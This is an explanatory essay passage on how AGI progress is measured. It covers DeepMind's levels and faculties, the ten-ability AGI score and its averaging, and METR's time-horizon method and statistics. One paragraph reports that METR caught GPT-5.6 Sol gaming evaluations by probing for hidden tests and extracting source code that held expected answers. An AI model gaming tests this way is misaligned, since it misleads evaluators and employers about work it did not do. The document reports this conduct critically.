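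A general rating requires the AI to reach the standard on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't give a number, but they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%. An AI that reached the median on 85 of 100 tasks would be a Competent AGI if the rule required 80, but only an Emerging AGI if it required 90.

"Levels of AGI" treats learning new skills as essential to generality because developers can't prepare a system for every use in advance. The paper also proposes testing whether a system knows when to ask for help and can work out what other people know. At the online shop, an agent with these abilities might notice that it didn't know why the payment system was resending charges, and ask before deleting the code that resends them. Under the paper's definition, physical skills add to a system's generality but aren't required for AGI.

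The levels help explain why people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas's view that the first large language models were already AGI corresponds to Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's charter definition at Exceptional, the 99th percentile. This is a demanding interpretation, since the charter requires an AI to outperform "humans" without specifying unusually skilled ones. They consider Competent AGI the closest match for many other definitions, including Legg's.

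The grid measures range much more crudely than performance, using only two columns, "narrow" and "general". In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose several levels of generality instead of two. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they would use five, depending on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. This seems a clear improvement for judging an AI that can do nearly all coding tasks but few other computer tasks, because neither "narrow" nor "general" describes it well.

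### Where DeepMind's researchers place current systems

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but Emerging at most others, including mathematics. The models therefore counted as Emerging AGI overall. A later revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but still listed no general system above Emerging.

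The mathematics rating is now badly out of date, but the overall rating is harder to judge. In *Do we already have AGI?*, a 2026 essay written when GPT-5.4 was current, Todd defended the Emerging rating by listing things that AI still did worse than almost everyone. These included managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to redecorate a bathroom, and learning from experience over periods longer than about a week.

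Several DeepMind researchers, including Legg, still treated human-level AGI as a future achievement later in 2026. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it may be possible within the next decade or less. The paper mentions OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, so they evidently don't regard such mathematical feats as enough for AGI. But they did not place GPT-6 Astra on the grid.

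The grid alone couldn't show whether Astra is a Competent AGI, because Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no set of tasks for testing it. They wanted researchers from many fields to help build one, and testers to keep adding to it. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier, because testers only need to find some tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

In 2026, Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a first step towards measuring this, though they would measure mental abilities rather than performance in jobs. They divide cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add two more that combine these, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI and a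 large sample of people, then calculate the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms on each of the ten faculties.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. An AI below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. An AI at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want more evidence before drawing conclusions.

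The 2026 proposal compares an AI with a representative sample of adults rather than with skilled ones, so an AI at the 99th percentile in every faculty could still be worse than most payments engineers at repairing a payment system.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three invented systems and report no profile of a real one. They found too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They launched a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build the missing tests when DeepMind announced the framework in March 2026.

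### The ten-ability AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al.) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper's scale runs from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

The structure of the ten-ability AGI score comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a widely used account of human intelligence. Psychologists developed CHC with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who remember lists of words well also tend to remember lists of numbers well, both tests may draw on the same ability. CHC arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, a small number of broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow ones such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Most major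 intelligence tests are now based on CHC.

The AGI score adapts CHC's broad abilities into ten and gives each a maximum of 10 percentage points:

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Find the net force on an object moving at constant velocity | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
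| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story that the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
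| Auditory processing | Decide whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability has parts with their own weights. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 4 points for induction (finding a rule from examples), 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people know, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, understanding others and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10. In one question about understanding others, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the AI has to judge whether the shopper is likely to know about the mould.

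The score has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples and let graders use the best tests available, so two careful graders could give the same AI different scores. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes some of the evidence behind the published scores. GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of very specific factual questions, without internet access. It therefore received no points for avoiding hallucinations, which is worth 4 of the 10 points for retrieval.

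The largest gap was long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero because they retain nothing new from one session to the next. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, thinks fixing this needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024. He expects ordinary research and engineering to close the other gaps.

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 in an agentic harness would beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, but would not reach 100% on every ability.

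Results on other tests suggest that at least some of the ten scores have changed greatly since then. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that earlier in 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the test's games, which come without instructions. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. The games require a player to infer hidden rules from feedback, much like the card-sorting test of adaptation on which GPT-5 scored zero. Adaptation is worth only 1 point, so a perfect result would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 58%.

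A new score would have been an obvious way to test Huang's claim that AGI had arrived with Astra, but Marcus, another co-author of the definition, responded with the ten tasks from his bet. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* calls this moving the goalposts, because several of those tasks seem to require superintelligence. That complaint is fair for the three tasks that require prize-winning work.

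### Averaging the abilities

The total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Suppose an AI scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on long-term memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90\%$$

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

$$\left(100^9 \times 0\right)^{1/10} = 0\%$$

The geometric mean fits the idea of matching a human at any task better, because an AI that can't retain anything new will fail every task that requires it to, whatever its other strengths. It is still too lenient if "any" is read literally. If the AI's storage score rose to 50%, its geometric mean would be 93%, even though it would have only half the human level of one ability. The strictest measure would be the lowest of the ten scores, which would be 50% in this case.

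Both alternatives can give capable people misleadingly low scores. A deaf engineer would get close to zero on auditory processing, and therefore on the geometric mean. Yet the same engineer may be excellent at repairing payment software and has general intelligence by any sensible standard. A missing ability matters only for tasks that need it, so the lowest score among the abilities a job uses would be a better guide to whether an AI can do that job.

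The choice of mean doesn't affect whether an AI reaches 100%, since every mean requires a perfect score on every ability, but it matters a lot for lower thresholds. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note to the essay saying that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. But with an arithmetic mean, an AI could score above 95% with nine perfect abilities and slightly more than half the human level on the tenth.

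*A Definition of AGI* acknowledges the problem. It gives the same example of an AI that scores 90% with no long-term memory storage, describes this as a form of "amnesia", and recommends reporting all ten scores along with the total. It also accepts that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also uses CHC but gives half the weight to sensory and motor abilities, so an AI with perfect reasoning, language and mathematics but no sensory or motor ability would score 50%. The ten-ability score leaves out movement and touch. An AI that lacked only sight and hearing would lose all 20 points for visual and auditory processing and 8 of the 10 for working memory, so it could score at most 72%. It would probably score less, because some of the speed tests also need sight or hearing.

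Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to replace the arithmetic mean with a combination of many means. For ten scores $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$, the generalised mean with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati's measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from $-1$ to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% on it and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. (The 58% for GPT-5 is one point above the total that *A Definition of AGI* now gives.)

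The measure rewards improvement in the weakest ability. In Fourati's example, if GPT-5's storage score rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 54%.

A technical choice makes the new scores less solid than they look. The formula fails for negative $p$ if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny floor value. GPT-5 therefore gets a geometric mean of 16% despite its zero for storage. That figure corresponds to a floor of one millionth of the human level. With the same floor, the AI with nine perfect scores and one zero gets

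$$\left(10^{-6}\right)^{1/10} \approx 25\%$$

instead of 0%, and about 38% on Fourati's full measure. With a floor of 1% of the human level, its geometric mean would be 63%. No test of memory could distinguish an ability of one millionth from none at all, so the size of the floor is essentially arbitrary.

Fourati also argues that 24% is a more faithful figure for GPT-5 because it is closer to the model's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10% to 18%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and an easier set of puzzles would have made the arithmetic mean look like the better match. The stronger case for Fourati's measure is that a severe weakness can limit everything else an AI does. Following the advice to publish all ten scores would show such a weakness more directly, without requiring anyone to choose a floor.

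### Using tests for people on machines

A short test can reveal a lot about what else a person can do, because human abilities tend to be correlated. Mitchell argues in Scientific American that the same inference doesn't work for machines, because a machine may score well on an exam without being able to do what a person with that score could. It may have seen similar questions in training, or found a way to answer them that doesn't work elsewhere. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) asks whether applying CHC to language models at all is a category error.

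Results from puzzle tests give this objection some support. According to Khoja and Hiscott, AI models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. When testers described the same puzzles in words, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. In another case, an engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, which people would hardly notice, and the models' results fell sharply. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. If so, the tests mostly measured the models' vision, even though they measure reasoning in people.

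In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities one by one, which makes it harder for an AI's strengths to hide its weaknesses. They recommend that testers rephrase questions or use similar new ones to guard against memorised answers. They also usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient to show an ability.

These precautions deal fairly well with memorisation, but they do less to show that a low score has the same cause in a machine as in a person, or that a high score implies the same range of other skills. DeepMind's researchers share some of this concern. Morris and colleagues say researchers should check whether tests from psychology suit computers before using them, and Burnell and colleagues want each faculty tested in several formats, with the questions kept private.

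It is also unclear how well an AI's ability scores predict the work it can complete. *A Definition of AGI* says that its score doesn't directly predict automation. It aims to measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and deliberately leaves out specialised, economically valuable know-how. Burnell and colleagues expect the faculties they list to matter for real work, so that an AI that plans poorly would struggle with long jobs, but they say that researchers still need to demonstrate this. They don't think ability profiles should replace tests of complete jobs, which companies such as OpenAI have begun to run.

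Outside tools create a different problem, because they can stand in for an ability the AI lacks. An AI that invents facts can look them up instead, and one that can't store memories can reread its notes at the start of every session. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and won't scale to jobs that need weeks of accumulated context, and that a search engine can't replace the memory of private experience. They suggest a real solution might be an added component that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works.

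Burnell and colleagues agree that a memory test with internet access tests searching rather than memory. But they would score an AI together with its tools, so they propose that the human sample should at least have the same tools. Whether a tool should count depends on what the test is for. Banning notes makes sense when measuring memory, but not when testing whether an AI can match an engineer at work, because engineers depend on written records too.

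### Grading a repair at the online shop

The agent that fixes the online shop's double-charging fault succeeds in eight out of ten attempts. To place it on DeepMind's grid, a tester would need results for people who can repair payment software. If the median engineer in that group succeeded 75% of the time and an engineer at the 90th percentile succeeded 95% of the time, the agent's 80% would make it Competent at this repair, but not Expert. If the group included only engineers who had maintained this particular system for years, its median might be 98%, and the agent would fall below Competent. Neither result would show whether the agent was a Competent AGI, which also depends on most other non-physical tasks.

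The ten-ability score can't be used to grade the repair directly, because programming isn't one of the ten abilities. A well-educated adult can score 100% without ever having written code, while GPT-5, which scored 57%, could write programs that most such adults couldn't. DeepMind's 2026 list of abilities includes understanding code, writing it and knowing about it. But few people in a representative sample of adults can program, so even a mediocre coding agent would rank near the top.

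The ten scores are more useful for explaining why the agent fails. The job relies on reading the bug report, reasoning about the cause and recalling, without inventing details, how payment systems behave, but it hardly uses hearing. It also needs long-term memory storage once the work lasts longer than one session. If the engineer tells the agent on Monday that the system resends charges because of an old outage, an agent with no stored memory may still delete the resending code in a new session on Thursday.

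A file of notes would probably prevent the mistake. The agent would then do better on DeepMind's levels, which depend on performance, but its storage score would stay at zero if the tester didn't count the notes. That zero would matter little to the shop for a week's work. After two years, though, the agent might have to find one line about an old outage among thousands of notes, and it would first have to realise that it needed to look.

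## Measuring coding by how long the work takes people: METR's time horizon

METR measures programming work directly and grades each task by how long skilled people take to do it. If they take about two hours to fix a bug, the fix is a two-hour task, whatever mental abilities it requires. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the AI will succeed at a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%.

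A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people. The AI's own working time has no effect on it, so the figure doesn't mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its estimates, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

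### How METR calculates a horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The horizon therefore mostly measures performance on coding tasks rather than computer tasks in general. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives writing a specified function and training a classifier as typical examples. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Each task comes with full instructions, and a program scores the result.

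METR counts work as a single task only if people couldn't easily split it up and do the parts separately. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can be a single long task, because each repair may expose a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to the particular code. Typically, about four people attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no valid timings for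 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

Fixing the online shop's double-charging fault would be a two-hour task on this scale if contractors who had never seen the payment system took about two hours to do it. The task would still count as two hours even though the engineer who maintains the system might need only twenty minutes.

METR then tries a new AI model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a harness, before running it six times on every task in the main suite, with limits on time and tokens. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and the human reviewers decide how to rescore them.

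The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer. Let $p(t)$ be the AI's chance of success at a task that takes a person time $t$. Then

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when $t = h$, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls with length. The odds of success are $(h/t)^{\beta}$, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds by $2^{\beta}$. METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each AI. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$, in the form that METR (2026) uses:

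$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80%, the term in brackets is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

Take an AI with a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. Huxiu gave these figures for GPT-6 Astra, but they more probably belong to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), an article published months before Astra's launch, puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The ratio of the two horizons is 720 to 70 minutes, so $4^{1/\beta} \approx 10.3$ and $\beta \approx 0.59$. The same curve then gives a 99% horizon of

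$$720 \times \left(\frac{1}{99}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 0.32 \text{ minutes}$$

or about 19 seconds. An AI that can do a long day's work half the time would, on this curve, be dependable to one failure in a hundred only at tasks that take a person less time than reading this paragraph.

This calculation illustrates how much depends on the required reliability, but it isn't a measurement, because METR doesn't measure success rates that high. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short and hard to time people on, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Even the 80% horizon partly depends on the 50% one because, as METR (2026) points out, a curve with two parameters can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a new model solves some very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks.

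The choice of curve matters even more at 99%. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical problems and treats the logistic curve as a convenient shape with no theory of failure behind it. The study also tries a curve on which success decays exponentially with human time. That is what would happen if an AI had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute's worth of human work, as in the earlier example of a 20-step job with independent errors. The two curves rank AI models in much the same order, but they give very different horizons at high reliability when both start from 12 hours at 50%:

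| Required success rate | Logistic curve through 12 hours and 70 minutes | Exponential decay from 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 10 minutes |

The 80% figures suggest that AI fails more short tasks and solves more very long ones than it would if its chance of failing were the same for each minute of task length, which would make its success rate decay exponentially. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. An agent using GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs.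 If METR's curve described each task separately and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%.

A 50% horizon is therefore closer to "can do half of the tasks of this length" than to "has an even chance at each". This means retrying would help the online shop less than the earlier calculation suggested, because that calculation assumed independent attempts. If the double charge is one of the faults the agent always gets wrong, ten attempts will all fail.

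### The results from March 2025 to November 2026

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and applied it to models going back to 2019. They found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months, starting from two seconds for GPT-2. In its blog post on the paper, METR observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step. It also cautioned that the agents couldn't reliably do fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance.

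In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
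| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure of 196 days for version 1.1 reuses the original estimates for the three oldest models. A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17, so any forecast that extends the trend depends heavily on the starting year. The choice of tasks also matters. With the new suite, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

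Long tasks were still scarce, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its chart that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. METR was running out of tasks that AIs failed, and it needed enough of them to find the task length at which an AI fails half the time.

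Two evaluations in June showed how serious the shortage had become. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit on what the model could do, but could not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, though, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

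METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. On one task, Sol submitted intermediate answers containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Counting them as successes would credit Sol with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures would mean assuming it couldn't have done the work without cheating. An employer comparing Sol with an engineer would have good reason to count them as failures, since an engineer who passed the tests this way wouldn't have fixed anything.

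On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage by The Information, reports that the horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

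These figures roughly agree with the earlier ones. The horizon rose from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 hours for Astra in September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, multiplies the horizon by ten each year. This doubling time is longer than the 89 days in version 1.1 for models since 2024, but the two figures come from different tasks and models, so the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed.

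The longer tasks also weaken the human side of the comparison. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This is understandable, since timing four engineers on a 40-hour task would take a month of skilled work for one point on the chart. The figure of "about a working week" for Astra is therefore based mostly on estimates by people who know the work, not on times METR measured.

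### Tasks that need judgment

All of METR's earlier tasks had answers that a program could check. Companies also train their models heavily on this kind of work, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, is much easier when software can check the results. It is harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. An AI could therefore have a long horizon on checkable tasks and still be poor at deciding what is worth doing.

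The November update tested this on two kinds of work that matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

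The models were nevertheless improving at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated the best results "clearly below the bar", and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reached "borderline above the bar". Apparently, a design can pass METR's bar and still not be worth using. "Useful to METR" is therefore a high standard, and the headline result is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, and plenty of competent programmers would also fail to produce one that METR wanted. Comparing the models with people would require knowing how often METR's staff would accept human applicants' designs if they didn't know who wrote them.

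The philosophy result does include a human comparison, so it is better evidence of a gap, but few software jobs use the skill it tests directly. Programmers often use a similar skill when they read two plausible arguments about how to build a system and have to decide which is stronger. At the online shop, for example, one engineer might argue for deleting the code that resends charges and another for keeping it. Automatic tests wouldn't settle the question, so the shop wouldn't find out who was right until the next outage.

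METR can't yet estimate a doubling time for judgment tasks because its suite contains few of them, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the models' weakness on them. If deciding what to test counts as a software task, the results on the two judgment tasks are enough to show that the models don't match humans at every software task, though not how large the gap is.

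### What horizon would match a person

Forecasters who extend METR's trend to predict when an AI will match a human programmer have to choose a horizon that counts as matching, such as a month or a year. Any particular choice is hard to defend, because people fail too, and more often on longer and harder tasks, including some in METR's own suite. A person's success rate therefore also forms a curve that falls with task length, with its own 50% and 80% horizons. Matching that person means doing at least as well at each task length, which depends on the whole curve.

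Suppose logistic curves describe both sides, with parameters $h_A$ and $\beta_A$ for the AI and $h_P$ and $\beta_P$ for people. The AI is at least as likely to succeed at tasks of length $t$ when

$$\beta_A(\log h_A - \log t) \ge \beta_P(\log h_P - \log t)$$

Each side is a straight line when plotted against $\log t$. Two straight lines cross unless they are parallel, so an AI whose success falls off faster than people's will do worse than people on long enough tasks, however long its 50% horizon is. The AI matches people at every task length only if the lines are parallel and the AI's line is at least as high. In practice, it would be enough for the AI's line to stay at least as high over the range of task lengths that people actually work on.

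Take the AI with horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes, and an invented group of engineers with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and $\beta_P = 0.4$. The engineers' 80% horizon is about 19 minutes, so the AI beats them on both of the measures that METR publishes. The full curves look less favourable:

| Length of task | Engineers' success rate | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72% | 81% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 53% |
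| 40 hours | 36% | 33% |
| 160 hours | 25% | 18% |
| 1,000 hours | 14% | 7% |

The engineers do better than the AI on tasks longer than about 17 hours, and on a 1,000-hour task they succeed twice as often. Comparing only their time horizons would make the AI look better than it is.

A fixed horizon can also set the bar for human-level performance too high, because people fail at many long software projects. If engineers succeed at only a quarter of the 160-hour tasks, an AI that also succeeds at a quarter of them has matched the engineers at that length. Requiring the AI to have a 50% horizon of 160 hours would mean it had to succeed twice as often as they do.

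But the human curve would be difficult to measure. METR's contractors work alone, on unfamiliar code, and under pressure to finish quickly. A contractor who gives up after six hours counts as a failure, but an employee with the same problem might ask a colleague and finish it the next day. The contractors' curve is therefore probably lower than the curve for people at work, perhaps much lower on long tasks, so matching it would be a fairly low standard for an AI. Paying contractors more for success, or letting them ask for help, would raise the human curve and move the point of parity even if the AI stayed the same.

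For tasks of several months, there is hardly a human success curve for an AI to match. Nobody is going to pay dozens of engineers to do the same six-month project independently just to measure how often they fail. Teams also usually do projects of that size, so a single person's curve extended to a year would describe solo work that rarely happens.

These measurement problems don't make a single threshold any more plausible, but they do mean that a claim of parity should state the range of task lengths on which people have been tested. Matching METR's contractors on tasks from one minute to 16 hours would be a definite result for an AI. Saying that it also matched them on a three-month project would be extrapolation, because neither the AI nor the contractors would have been tested on work that long.

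### Statistical checks

The logistic curve assumes that a given multiple of human time always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of version 1.1 and the results of 26 AIs. They replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's formula with a flexible function $f$ that had the same shape for every AI:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b f(x) - a}}$$

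Here $x$ is the logarithm of the human time $t$, $a$ is the AI's ability, $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI, and $b$ is the same for every AI. Over most of the range, $f$ turned out to be close to the straight line that METR's assumption implies, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. An AI whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

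Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting. Their two models predicted better than a logistic baseline on all 12 scores they used. The improvement was concentrated among AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest AIs, the new curves nearly coincide with the old one, so the criticism applies more to how fast AI improved in 2023 and 2024 than to the estimates for 2026.

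They also found that the abilities $a$ from their second model almost exactly matched METR's horizons when only the scale was adjusted ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's chart thus seems to track the general ability of AI at these tasks very well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate. That is nearly all that matters for comparing one AI with another. It helps less in comparing an AI with people, because that comparison depends on the labels in human time.

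The shape of $f$ beyond the longest tasks is unknown, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay close to a straight line. Their warning applies to the November update. If difficulty hardly rises between a day's work and a week's, Astra's much longer horizon could reflect a modest improvement. If it rises steeply, the improvement was even larger than it looks. Human time may also be a poor guide outside software. METR found that it barely predicted AI's success at understanding videos.

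The human times are uncertain too, but METR's original analysis treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, allowed for this uncertainty in a reanalysis published on November 29, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

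The trend is much steadier than the horizons because a constant error in the human times doesn't affect it. If every human time were too short by a factor $k$, every horizon would be too short by the same factor, and $\log h$ would shift by the same amount for every AI. This would move the line through the points without changing its slope.

A factor of 2.3 in either direction puts a 40-hour horizon between about 17 and 92 hours, or between two working days and more than two working weeks, so the exact length of Astra's one-week horizon doesn't mean much. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same factor corresponds to only about four months of progress. The uncertainty therefore matters a lot for judging whether a particular model matches people today, and much less for estimating roughly when one might.

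ErnestScribbler identifies one bias that could also change the trend. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make those tasks look shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them. This error would grow with difficulty, so METR would underestimate the horizons of recent models by more than those of older models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. Testing this would require METR's data on who did which tasks.

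Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four different trends to the data from version 1.1 and found that they described it about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also concluded that METR's 80% horizons were wrong by about a factor of ten. This error is much larger than any ErnestScribbler found for the 50% horizon, and it is consistent with METR's own warning that its curve has too few parameters to estimate the two horizons separately. Employers usually care more about the 80% horizon, which is the less dependable of the two.

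### Eight-hour tasks and eight-hour jobs

METR rejects the idea that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could automate jobs in which people work eight-hour days. Its estimates of task length are based on people who start with no knowledge of the project, much like a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who has worked on the same code for years could do many of these tasks far faster, so an eight-hour horizon may correspond to much less than eight hours of that person's work.

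This works against the correction for failed attempts, which made the horizons longer. Both can be right, because counting failures gives a better estimate of how long a typical newcomer would need, while METR's point about context concerns people who aren't newcomers.

The range of tasks is also narrow. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons themselves were very different in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An AI with an eight-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of only a few minutes on another kind of computer task, so a long horizon on coding tasks is weak evidence that an AI can match people at computer tasks generally.

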